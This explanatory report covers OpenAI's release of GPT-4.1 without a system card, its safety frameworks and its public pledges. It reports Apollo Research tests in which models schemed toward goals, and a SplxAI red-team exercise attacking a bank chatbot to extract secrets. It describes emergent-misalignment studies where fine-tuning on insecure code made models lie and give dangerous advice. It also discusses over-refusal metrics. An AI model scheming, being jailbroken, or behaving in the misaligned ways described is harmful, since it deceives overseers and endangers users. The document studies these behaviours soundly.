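# OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub and its safety documents after GPT-4.1

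## What is a system card, and what had OpenAI promised to publish?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to explain how it tested the model for safety and what it found. On 14 April 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released a language model called GPT-4.1 without a system card. The next day the newsletter Obsolete quoted OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of current capability. A month later OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of safety test scores that it promised to update. Whether a shared page of scores can replace a separate document for each model depends on what a system card contains and on what OpenAI had told governments and the public it would publish.

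### What a system card contains

In June 2023, OpenAI explained the purpose of its cards in *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), a reply to a US government agency that had asked how to hold AI developers to account. The company argued that in most cases a card should describe a whole system, not just the model inside it, because a system's effects also depend on who can use it, for what, and how closely the developer watches for abuse. It also said that preparing the cards "helps shape our internal practices".

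When GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI's most recent full system card was the one for GPT-4.5, published on 27 February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). GPT-4.5 was then the company's largest model and was available as a research preview. In a summary of about a page, OpenAI says it trained the model by scaling up unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from raw data without labelled answers, and then refined the result with human feedback. It identifies the training data only by type: public data, data from partners, and datasets it built itself.

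A longer part covers disallowed content. OpenAI gave the model several sets of prompts, and an autograder (a program, usually a language model, that scores another model's answers) judged the replies on two measures. The first, not_unsafe, is the share of answers free of content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The second, not_overrefuse, is the share of harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a Python process, that the model complied with. Both are needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second. OpenAI also tested the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. For comparison, it ran the same tests on GPT-4o, its general-purpose model, and o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering.

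| Test in the GPT-4.5 card | Measure | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal set | not_unsafe | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Standard refusal set | not_overrefuse | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Challenging refusal set | not_unsafe | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Toxic conversations from real users (WildChat) | not_unsafe | 0.945 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Prompts combining text and images | not_overrefuse | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
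| Jailbreaks from human testers | accuracy | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Published jailbreak techniques (StrongReject) | safety against the most effective tenth | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.34 |

On the standard set, the three models have almost the same safety scores. The harder tests show differences, some of them large. GPT-4.5 complied with fewer than a third of the harmless requests that included an image, and it resisted the strongest published jailbreaks far less well than o1. An appendix breaks the scores down by type of content. For non-violent illicit requests in the challenging set, for example, GPT-4.5 scored 0.73 and o1 scored 0.92. Other tests in the card cover false statements about people, social bias, and attempts by users to override a developer's instructions.

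The card next covers red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its failures. OpenAI announces an external red-teaming campaign but explains that it prioritized test sets derived from attacks on earlier products over direct attacks by people. OpenAI reasoned that these sets were not yet saturated. A test is saturated when recent models all score so high that it can no longer distinguish them. GPT-4.5 gave acceptable answers to 51% of a set that OpenAI had built by attacking o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and to 46% of a set built for deep research, its tool for long web investigations.

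Two outside organisations examined GPT-4.5. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, put it in situations where scheming was the most effective way to reach a goal it had been told to pursue at all costs. GPT-4.5 schemed in three of six such tests, while o1 had schemed in all six. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had seven days with an earlier version of the model and saw a subset of OpenAI's internal results. It estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks of around 30 minutes with 50% reliability. Below METR's results, OpenAI printed a caution that third parties can give only limited assurances of safety by testing a fully trained model.

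### The Preparedness Framework

Much of the rest of the card reports tests under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to release them. The first version, published in December 2023, was a 27-page document that rated models by type and level of risk, as Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported. The types were cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. According to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), staff score each risk before and after safeguards. A model that still scores above "medium" with its safeguards on may not go to users, and OpenAI must stop developing one that still scores above "high". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders,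 and a committee of the board can delay a major release. The framework left bias, hallucination and ordinary misuse to other work, so a system card covers more than the framework does. OpenAI published a second version of the framework on 15 April 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated GPT-4.5 medium risk overall, which is within the limit for release. It rated the model medium for persuasion and for weapons, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. The card gives the evidence for each rating. With 12 attempts at each task, the model completed 53% of hacking challenges at high-school level but only 2% at professional level. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version without safeguards scored up to 59%, depending on the stage, and the version with safeguards scored zero at every stage because it refused to answer.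 That zero depends on the model continuing to refuse, and the card also reports a score of 0.34 for resistance to strong jailbreaks.

OpenAI also lists its safeguards. It filtered a narrow set of weapons-related material out of the training data, trained the model on how to handle political persuasion tasks, and monitored use for cyberattacks and influence operations. OpenAI published all of this even though, according to the same card, the model "is not a frontier model".

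### GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 less than seven weeks later, in three sizes called GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. They were available only through the API, which programmers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported in *GPT-4.1* that all three took text and images as input, produced text, and could handle just over a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) at once. ChatGPT users did not get the new models at launch, but OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that it had added many of the same improvements to the latest GPT-4o.

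The largest gains were in coding and following instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that a model must fix, GPT-4.1 solved 54.6%, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because it could not run them, and put the score at 52.1% if those count as failures. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of instructions over a long conversation, the score rose from 27.8% to 38.3%. GPT-4.1 also cost 26% less than GPT-4o for a typical query. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3%, above GPT-4o's 46.0% but below o1's 75.7%.

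The appendix to the launch post groups its results under academic knowledge, coding, instruction following, long context, vision and function calling, with no heading for safety. In the same post, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API, because GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost. Developers who switched to GPT-4.1 moved from a model with a system card of about 30 pages to a model without a system card.

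### What OpenAI had pledged

The most detailed promise dates from 21 July 2023, when OpenAI and six other companies agreed to a set of voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. The sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is a reporting duty. Companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

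- the safety evaluations that the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it can responsibly disclose them;
- significant limits in performance that affect where people should use the model;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing of whether the model was fit to deploy.

OpenAI used system cards to meet this duty. In February 2025, it described what its cards contain, repeating much of this list almost word for word, and then named the cards it had released "since signing the voluntary commitments".

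The scope is much narrower than the phrase "all new significant model public releases" suggests. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples of that frontier are the leading models of mid-2023: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, described this explicit focus on frontier models as notable. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the day of each release. On the first reading, the threshold stays at GPT-4 and more and more new models exceed it. On the second, the commitments cover only a model that overtakes every rival, which excludes most releases. The text also doesn't explain how to measure whether one model is "overall" more powerful than another, which in practice left each company to judge its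 own.

No one could enforce the commitments. The text provides for no inspector or penalty, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* made the same point at the time. But the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground, so no expiry date had released OpenAI from them by April 2025.

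OpenAI's next statement had no such limit. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in the autumn of 2023, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies in nine areas (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). In its answer, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, OpenAI (2023) called publishing system cards "a key part of our approach to accountability" and said that it did so "for new AI systems that we deploy". It pointed to the cards for DALL-E 3, its image generator, and for GPT-4's ability to read images, and said it had published each before adding the feature to ChatGPT. The company had used the same sentence about system cards in its reply to the American agency that June, before the White House commitments existed.

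This statement described the purpose of a system card more broadly than anything OpenAI had agreed with the White House, but it was a weaker promise. OpenAI was describing its current practice and made no commitment about future models. The British government had requested the statement, but if OpenAI departed from it, the government could only say so publicly.

OpenAI made its third pledge at the AI summit in Seoul. The British government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024, and OpenAI announced its agreement the same day. The commitments mainly concern safety frameworks like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a framework, to state the level at which it would consider a risk intolerable,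 and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments.

Under the Seoul text, companies are to report publicly what individual models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate, wording taken from the heading of the White House reporting duty. Obsolete went further and described publishing safety results at launch as a practice OpenAI had committed to at Seoul. The reporting phrase itself sets no deadline or format. OpenAI also had not always published system cards at launch. It released deep research in February 2025, some weeks before the card, which it had promised only "before we expand access".

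The Seoul pledge had no more legal force than the one before it. In Tech Monitor's *AI safety commitments*, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had written a safety report for the summit, welcomed the pledge and said this "voluntary commitment" would need regulation alongside it. A year later, Obsolete wrote that American developers could still break such commitments "without real consequence".

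Meanwhile OpenAI had begun to describe its own practice more narrowly. In 2023 it said the cards were for "new AI systems that we deploy". In February 2025, ahead of the next summit in Paris, it wrote that it "regularly publishes system cards for new frontier AI systems". It gave a third description on 15 April 2025, one day after GPT-4.1 launched, in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers. The report says that OpenAI "typically" releases cards for significant launches "that advance the frontier of capabilities or that present novel net-new risks", though the preceding paragraph says more loosely that it publishes them for "our frontier models and other significant launches". That part of the report ends with links to eleven system cards and one addendum, a shorter document that extends an existing card.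 The list includes GPT-4.5 but not GPT-4.1.

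## Was GPT-4.1 a frontier model?

OpenAI defended the missing system card in two ways, a month apart. In April 2025, its spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Obsolete that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, "so there won't be a separate system card released for it". The argument depends on an unstated rule that only frontier models get their own cards, and the statement did not define "frontier model".

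Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a fuller version in a post on X on 14 May 2025, the day OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. He gave three reasons for treating the model differently: it introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as images or sound), it introduced no new ways of interacting with a model, and it "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". The safety considerations were therefore "substantial" but "different from frontier models", according to Windows Report's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model*. Heidecke added that GPT-4.1 built on the safety work for GPT-4o and performed on par with that model on OpenAI's standard safety tests, according to McKay's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*.

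Heidecke's version is better because outsiders can check his reasons. His first two points hold up reasonably well. GPT-4.1 took in text and images, as GPT-4o did, and developers reached both through the same API, although GPT-4.1 could read about eight times as much text at once. But a model that raises substantial safety considerations of a different kind is a reason to write a different kind of document, and Heidecke's reasons don't explain why there was none at launch.

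His third point depends on o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, which launched on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1. Some customers had already used o3 indirectly through deep research, which always ran on it, according to *GPT-4.5*, Interconnects' article on the GPT-4.5 launch. But developers could not choose o3 in the API on 14 April.

### The rule that only frontier models get cards

OpenAI had not followed this rule in the preceding weeks. In February, it published a full card with safety results for GPT-4.5, even though it wrote in the same card that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. OpenAI reasoned that the model brought no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with its reasoning models, and scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most tests for severe risks. Heidecke later made a similar argument about GPT-4.1. For GPT-4.5, this reasoning at most led OpenAI to shorten the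 testing process for severe risks.

OpenAI also seems to have been unsure of the label. Fortune (2025) reported that the company deleted the sentence saying GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model from the GPT-4.5 paper within hours, for unclear reasons. Interconnects rejected that description outright because GPT-4.5 was the biggest model the public had ever been able to test. OpenAI was judging by what the model could newly do and Interconnects mostly by its size, and these criteria can give opposite answers for the same model.

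A second counterexample came two days after GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) covers o4-mini, a smaller model than o3 that would fail Heidecke's intelligence test. METR estimated that o4-mini could complete tasks of about 1 hour and 15 minutes with 50% reliability, compared with 1 hour and 30 minutes for o3. OpenAI published o4-mini's scores next to o3's throughout the card. This shows that being weaker than o3 didn't prevent OpenAI from publishing a model's results, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 needed its own card, because adding a related model to an existing card takes less work than writing a new one.

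### GPT-4.1 and the models on sale on 14 April

In its launch post, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with models that developers could already use. It ran the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini at their "high" setting.

| Test (scores in %) | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | 35.1 | 32.6 | 37.3 | 32.1 | 18.0 |
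| Aider polyglot, whole files (coding exercises) | 51.6 | 30.7 | – | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 38.3 | 27.8 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 39.9 |
| OpenAI-MRCR, 128,000 tokens (finding one of two similar passages) | 57.2 | 31.9 | 38.5 | 22.1 | 18.7 |

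GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o on every row, often by a wide margin. Among OpenAI's models, it led on SWE-bench Verified and on finding the right passage in a long text, but the reasoning models were far ahead in science and mathematics, and GPT-4.5 did better on freelance programming and long conversations. The models' ranking changes from test to test even within coding, so no single score can rank them by "intelligence" in Heidecke's sense.

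Competitors' models were ahead of GPT-4.1 in coding, the skill that OpenAI advertised most. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3%, according to Slashdot. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had left Claude out of its comparison. OpenAI did claim one record for GPT-4.1, a score of 72.0% on Video-MME, a test of understanding long videos.

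GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model on 14 April if the term means the best model overall, and OpenAI could argue this without citing o3. But if a model only has to set a new high in some important capability, OpenAI's own launch post supports calling GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

### The framework in force on launch day

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) still governed severe-risk testing when GPT-4.1 came out. In it, OpenAI promised to run its tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training, including every time effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. The framework did not define "frontier model" or exempt models weaker than OpenAI's best. No one could apply its "medium" limit for release to a model without a score.

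On this wording, the framework applies to GPT-4.1. The model scored 21 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified and 5 points higher than o3-mini, the best older model in OpenAI's comparison. Either gap looks like a non-trivial change in capability. Coding ability is also relevant to model autonomy, one of the four risks OpenAI tracked at the time. The definition of "medium" autonomy risk included completing well-specified coding tasks with basic supporting software. OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 "low" for autonomy, but it could not simply apply that rating to GPT-4.1, which fixed many more software problems. A "medium" rating would still have allowed release.

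The framework's wording doesn't support a narrower reading that would exclude GPT-4.1. That reading draws on two OpenAI statements from 2023. When OpenAI announced the framework that December, it promised to "evaluate all our frontier models", a passage that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. A few weeks earlier, in *Frontier risk and preparedness* (2023), OpenAI had described frontier models as future models that would exceed the most advanced existing ones. A reader could use that description to exclude GPT-4.1, but the framework has more authority than the announcement.

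The 2023 framework did not require OpenAI to publish results for each model. It mentioned system cards only as one of the company's existing safety processes. Releasing GPT-4.1 without a card therefore did not break the framework, but releasing it without severe-risk tests would have. The launch post reports no such tests, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had run them.

### The framework published a day later

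OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these rules on 15 April, with a section on which releases it covers. It applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing report on safeguards does not address. The lower threshold, called "High", marks a significant increase in an existing route to severe harm. In biology, for example, a model reaches it by giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI lists four examples of covered releases:

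- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company, "e.g., OpenAI o1 or OpenAI o3";
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by taking actions on its own) that substantially extends the frontier of capability;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as the release of its weights, if earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
- incremental updates or distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

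A distilled model is one that a developer trains on the outputs of another, usually larger, model.

GPT-4.1 probably falls outside the general rule. OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini did not reach "High" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, the three areas that the new version tracks. GPT-4.1 was weaker in most respects, so it was unlikely to have reached "High" before them. The examples mostly support this conclusion. OpenAI still did not define a frontier model, but the ones it named were o1 and o3. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 made agents "considerably more effective", but the model was a component for agents and not itself an agentic system. The third example concerns existing models, and GPT-4.1 was new.

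It is unclear whether the fourth example covers GPT-4.1. The model could count as an incremental update to GPT-4o, and its gains in coding were significant, but whether they were unexpected depends on forecasts inside OpenAI. A footnote makes an exemption more likely. Under it, models that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes (trains further for a purpose) from a model below "High" will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. OpenAI did not say in the launch post whether it had made GPT-4.1 in this way. It also has to test a model before it can know how much the model has improved.

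The Safety Advisory Group has the final say in doubtful cases. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions, and employees may request a summary, but the public has no such right.

Under a separate rule, OpenAI promises to release information about its severe-risk results "for major deployments", including the scope of testing and the reasons for the decision to deploy. It doesn't say what makes a deployment major. A model that replaced GPT-4.5 in the API and soon became the default in a large programming tool could easily qualify. But if OpenAI decides that the framework doesn't cover a model, it may have no severe-risk results to release. The version of the framework published on 15 April could not have excused a decision made before it took effect, though it shows how OpenAI was thinking that week.

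### The scope of the public pledges

It is unclear whether the White House commitments cover GPT-4.1, because the answer depends on which date the phrase "current industry frontier" refers to. If it refers to July 2023, the model is covered, because OpenAI said that it outperformed GPT-4o "across the board", and GPT-4o was GPT-4's successor. But GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier in April 2025, when o1 was better at science and mathematics and two rival models were better at coding.

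The title of the Seoul commitments also refers to frontier AI, so the same difficulty arises. Even if they covered GPT-4.1, OpenAI had done part of what they ask. It published long tables of the model's capabilities and some information on its limitations. For example, it warned that GPT-4.1 could take instructions more literally than earlier models, and it reported that accuracy on the long-text test in the table above fell from 57.2% at 128,000 tokens to 46.3% at a million. OpenAI's post was much less useful on appropriate uses, because it lists successful applications but no uses that developers should avoid.

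Only OpenAI's 2023 description of its own practice, which had no frontier test, clearly included GPT-4.1.

### What the critics objected to

Obsolete compared the GPT-4.1 decision with OpenAI's delayed system card for deep research, in which the company called the tool a frontier model. OpenAI had published a card at launch for GPT-4.5, which did not have that label, so the label was a poor guide to what the company did in early 2025. The delay is also more serious than a missing card for a weaker model, since deep research was one of OpenAI's most capable systems.

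Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, complained that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). She concluded that "voluntary commitments only go so far". Her point is hard to dismiss in this case, because OpenAI chose the term, left it undefined and then decided for itself that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

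Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by dropping a promise to test fine-tuned models from its new framework, though he was glad overall that it had updated the document. A comparison of the two versions supports his main point. In 2023 OpenAI said it would test each model in a "worst known case" form, including versions it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with safeguards removed. It wanted to find out how dangerous a model could become if someone trained it to cause harm.

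In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI still promises to test a model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and to give it the best supporting software available. But that passage mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when the company plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A model that stays on OpenAI's servers may therefore never be tested with fine-tuning. The change log lists twelve key changes but does not mention the dropped promise to test fine-tuned models. Under the coverage rules, letting customers fine-tune an existing model can still bring that model under the framework again.

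Adler's complaint was about the framework as a whole, but it matters for GPT-4.1 because the older, stricter promise was still in force on the day of release. A system card would have shown whether OpenAI had kept that promise.

According to Obsolete, the Financial Times had reported a week earlier that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that its practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not very fair. The public had no document on GPT-4.1 to check either account against.

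### The case for OpenAI, and its limits

There is a good argument that the missing card did little harm. The Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone planning an attack on that scale would look for the most capable model available. If OpenAI has already tested stronger models and found their risk acceptable, a weaker one gives the attacker little new help. Safety staff have limited time, and that week it was better spent on o3.

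Mowshowitz took much the same view of GPT-4.1 in the week of its release. He thought the model was fine for practical purposes and added very little risk to what was already on the market. He assumed that the safety testers were busy with o3 and o4-mini, but he objected to the precedent. OpenAI had not offered even a sentence saying it had run its tests and found no added risk, so he could only assume that the model's safeguards met the company's earlier standards. He also pointed out that a faster and cheaper model can create new risks by making some harmful uses practical or profitable.

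The argument is strongest for biological weapons, where scientific knowledge matters a lot and GPT-4.1 trailed o1 and o3-mini. It is less convincing for cybersecurity, because a model that is less capable overall can match or beat a more capable one at a particular dangerous task. This happened with o4-mini and the larger o3. Pattern Labs, a security company, gave both models 36 hacking challenges before their release, and OpenAI published the results in the models' system card. Each model solved 23. o3 did better on the easy challenges, but o4-mini solved 9 of the 13 medium ones and o3 solved 7. The numbers are small, and neither model solved a hard challenge. Still, one would not have predicted a tie from a general ranking of the models, and GPT-4.1's particular strength was coding.

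A stronger model's safeguards also do not carry over to a weaker one. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think about its safety policies before they answer, which GPT-4.1 did not do. The GPT-4.5 system card shows that GPT-4o resisted the strongest published jailbreaks far less well than o1. If GPT-4.1 performed on par with GPT-4o on that test too, as Heidecke's statement suggests, it was much easier to misuse than o1, even though it was less capable in science. A slightly weaker model that complies may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses. OpenAI's tests of o1 or o3 are little evidence of how easily GPT-4.1 could be misused, and OpenAI made its statement about parity a month after developers had begun using the model.

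Most of the harms an ordinary user might meet, such as harassment, bad medical or legal advice, biased answers and invented facts, are far below the framework's threshold. They don't kill thousands of people, and a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to cause them. Reliability also doesn't always improve with capability, so each model has to be tested to find out how reliable it is. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI found that o3 gave false answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the older o1 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, which produces more correct answers and more false ones.

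OpenAI had also removed persuasion from its severe-risk framework. Goldman and Kahn reported that the company would now handle it through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. One researcher told them that this was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release. But the change left persuasion as one more subject that only an ordinary safety report would cover.

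The number of people who depend on a model also matters, and GPT-4.1 spread quickly. OpenAI's launch partners included Thomson Reuters, which tested it in an assistant for legal work, Blue J, which used it for tax research, and the investment firm Carlyle, which used it to extract financial data. On 8 May, GitHub began making GPT-4.1 the default in its programming assistant Copilot, including in agent mode, and announced the change as an upgrade from GPT-4o (GitHub, 2025). Six days later, GPT-4.1 reached paying ChatGPT users, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini for all users, including those on the free plan. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that both GPT-4.1 models would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change to the API at that time.

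A company that builds on such a model needs to know how often it invents facts, how often it refuses harmless requests and whether a user can talk it out of its instructions. OpenAI's system cards normally covered these topics, and comparing GPT-4.1's intelligence with o3's doesn't provide this information. Many people who used Copilot or a tax research tool had not chosen GPT-4.1 and may not have known which model they were using. OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model addressed a risk that was probably small for these people, but not the risks they were more likely to face.

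## What did outsiders find when they tested GPT-4.1?

On 22 April 2025, eight days after GPT-4.1 went on sale, the security company SplxAI published a safety test that business customers might have wanted from OpenAI. *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, which SplxAI said most companies' AI assistants used. SplxAI expected many of these companies to switch to GPT-4.1 without checking how safely it behaved.

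### A finance chatbot under attack

SplxAI invented an adviser for wealthy bank customers and wrote its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user interacts with it. SplxAI instructed the model to stay on financial topics, reject non-English messages and never mention competitors. It also put a made-up administrator login and payment token in the prompt to test whether an attacker could extract them. The company used its own software to strengthen the prompt, then ran more than 1,000 attacks on both models. The attacks covered 11 categories, including phishing, data theft, profanity and off-topic requests.

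SplxAI ran three rounds of tests. In the first, it gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the same prompt, which it had designed for GPT-4o. In the second, it edited that prompt to follow OpenAI's new advice on instructing GPT-4.1, but this did not close the gap between the models. GPT-4o completed about 9% of requests outside the chatbot's job, and GPT-4.1 completed nearly 30%. In the third, SplxAI wrote a new prompt based on OpenAI's advice, and GPT-4.1 rejected most of the attacks. SplxAI did not test GPT-4o with this last prompt.

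According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, GPT-4.1 permitted "intentional misuse" three times as often as GPT-4o in the test. In the examples that SplxAI published, the bank's chatbot created content and code for users, answered trivia questions and converted units. A bank has good reasons to prevent this, since it pays for every answer and its name is on them, but none of these tasks is dangerous in itself. Harmful content was a separate category, and SplxAI did not name it as one where the models clearly differed.

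The threefold figure is also uncertain because SplxAI reported it inconsistently. In its summary, SplxAI wrote that GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as many tests as GPT-4o with the old prompt and three times as many with the edited one, but it later gave the threefold figure for the old prompt.

SplxAI's explanation is that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally. GPT-4o infers from a general instruction what the developer doesn't want, while GPT-4.1 needs explicit instructions, and no developer can list every subject that a bank's chatbot should avoid. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist who worked on the test, told CyberScoop that explaining "everything else" to the model "explicitly is very hard". His team took four to five hours to write a prompt that worked, and it didn't also have to keep a real product running properly. OpenAI had warned in its launch post that GPT-4.1 could be more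 literal, but SplxAI complained that the post didn't tell customers to rewrite their existing prompts.

When CyberScoop asked OpenAI to clarify its policies, a spokesperson cited the new Preparedness Framework, including its rule on which releases it covers, and a 2023 post in which OpenAI said it would prioritize safety testing only for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The same words limit the scope of the White House commitments, so OpenAI was apparently relying on that limit for GPT-4.1. Neither passage helps customers find out what changes when one model replaces another.

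SplxAI had a commercial interest in the result because it sells the software it used to attack the chatbot and strengthen the prompt. It kept the full list of attacks as its intellectual property, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly. Starting from a prompt built for GPT-4o also favoured GPT-4o, although a customer who upgrades would start from such a prompt too. The success of the rewritten prompt suggests that the main danger was a careless upgrade. Lakera's *GPT-4.1 Risk Report* (2025) and Protect AI's *GPT-4.1 Assessment* also give risk scores for the model, but each security company used its own method, so their scores can't confirm SplxAI's.

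### What fine-tuning did to the model

Other researchers asked how easily a customer could make GPT-4.1 worse by training it further. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the original experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

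One of those researchers, Owain Evans, said in a talk dated 23 April that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o (Evans, 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*). The results were unpublished at the time.

Detailed numbers came a year later. For *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared both with the version OpenAI sold. They asked every version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o grade the answers for alignment, meaning roughly how honest and harmless they were. For *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with harmless conversations, as might happen if some bad examples slipped into a company's training data, and then counted the misaligned answers.

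| Version and test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning: alignment score out of 100 (Costa and Vicente) | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| Secure code: alignment score (Costa and Vicente) | 95.7 | 93.6 |
| Insecure code: alignment score (Costa and Vicente) | 67.7 | 41.9 |
| Mixes with up to 90% insecure code: misaligned answers to ordinary questions (Dubiński and colleagues) | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
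| Mix with 20% insecure code: same questions plus a coding instruction (Dubiński and colleagues) | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Mix with 90% insecure code: same questions plus a coding instruction (Dubiński and colleagues) | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Only the first row describes the model that OpenAI shipped, and in that row GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are indistinguishable. This fits Heidecke's claim that the two models performed on par in OpenAI's standard safety tests, but the support is weak because questions like "How do I make a quick buck?" don't press a model to do anything harmful.

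In the other rows, GPT-4.1 lost about 51 points after training on insecure code, while GPT-4o lost about 25 and two open models from the Qwen family lost 32 and 35. Training on secure code did not harm either OpenAI model, so the losses must come from the content of the examples. Costa and Vicente also gave the models a general knowledge test and found no detectable loss after the insecure training, so a company that checked only its fine-tuned model's knowledge would have missed the problem.

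Checking the model's behaviour might not have been enough either. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned models looked almost normal without the coding instruction. Adding it brought out the misaligned answers, even though it only told the models to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. In another experiment, the users in the training data had openly asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. When the researchers then presented their questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

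Studies disagree somewhat about how easily a developer can repair such a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct examples suppresses the problem. Dubiński and colleagues gave a damaged GPT-4o model 10,000 harmless examples and found that it then almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The rate was still about ten times higher with the coding instruction, but at 0.41% it was very low, and for most purposes the repair had worked.

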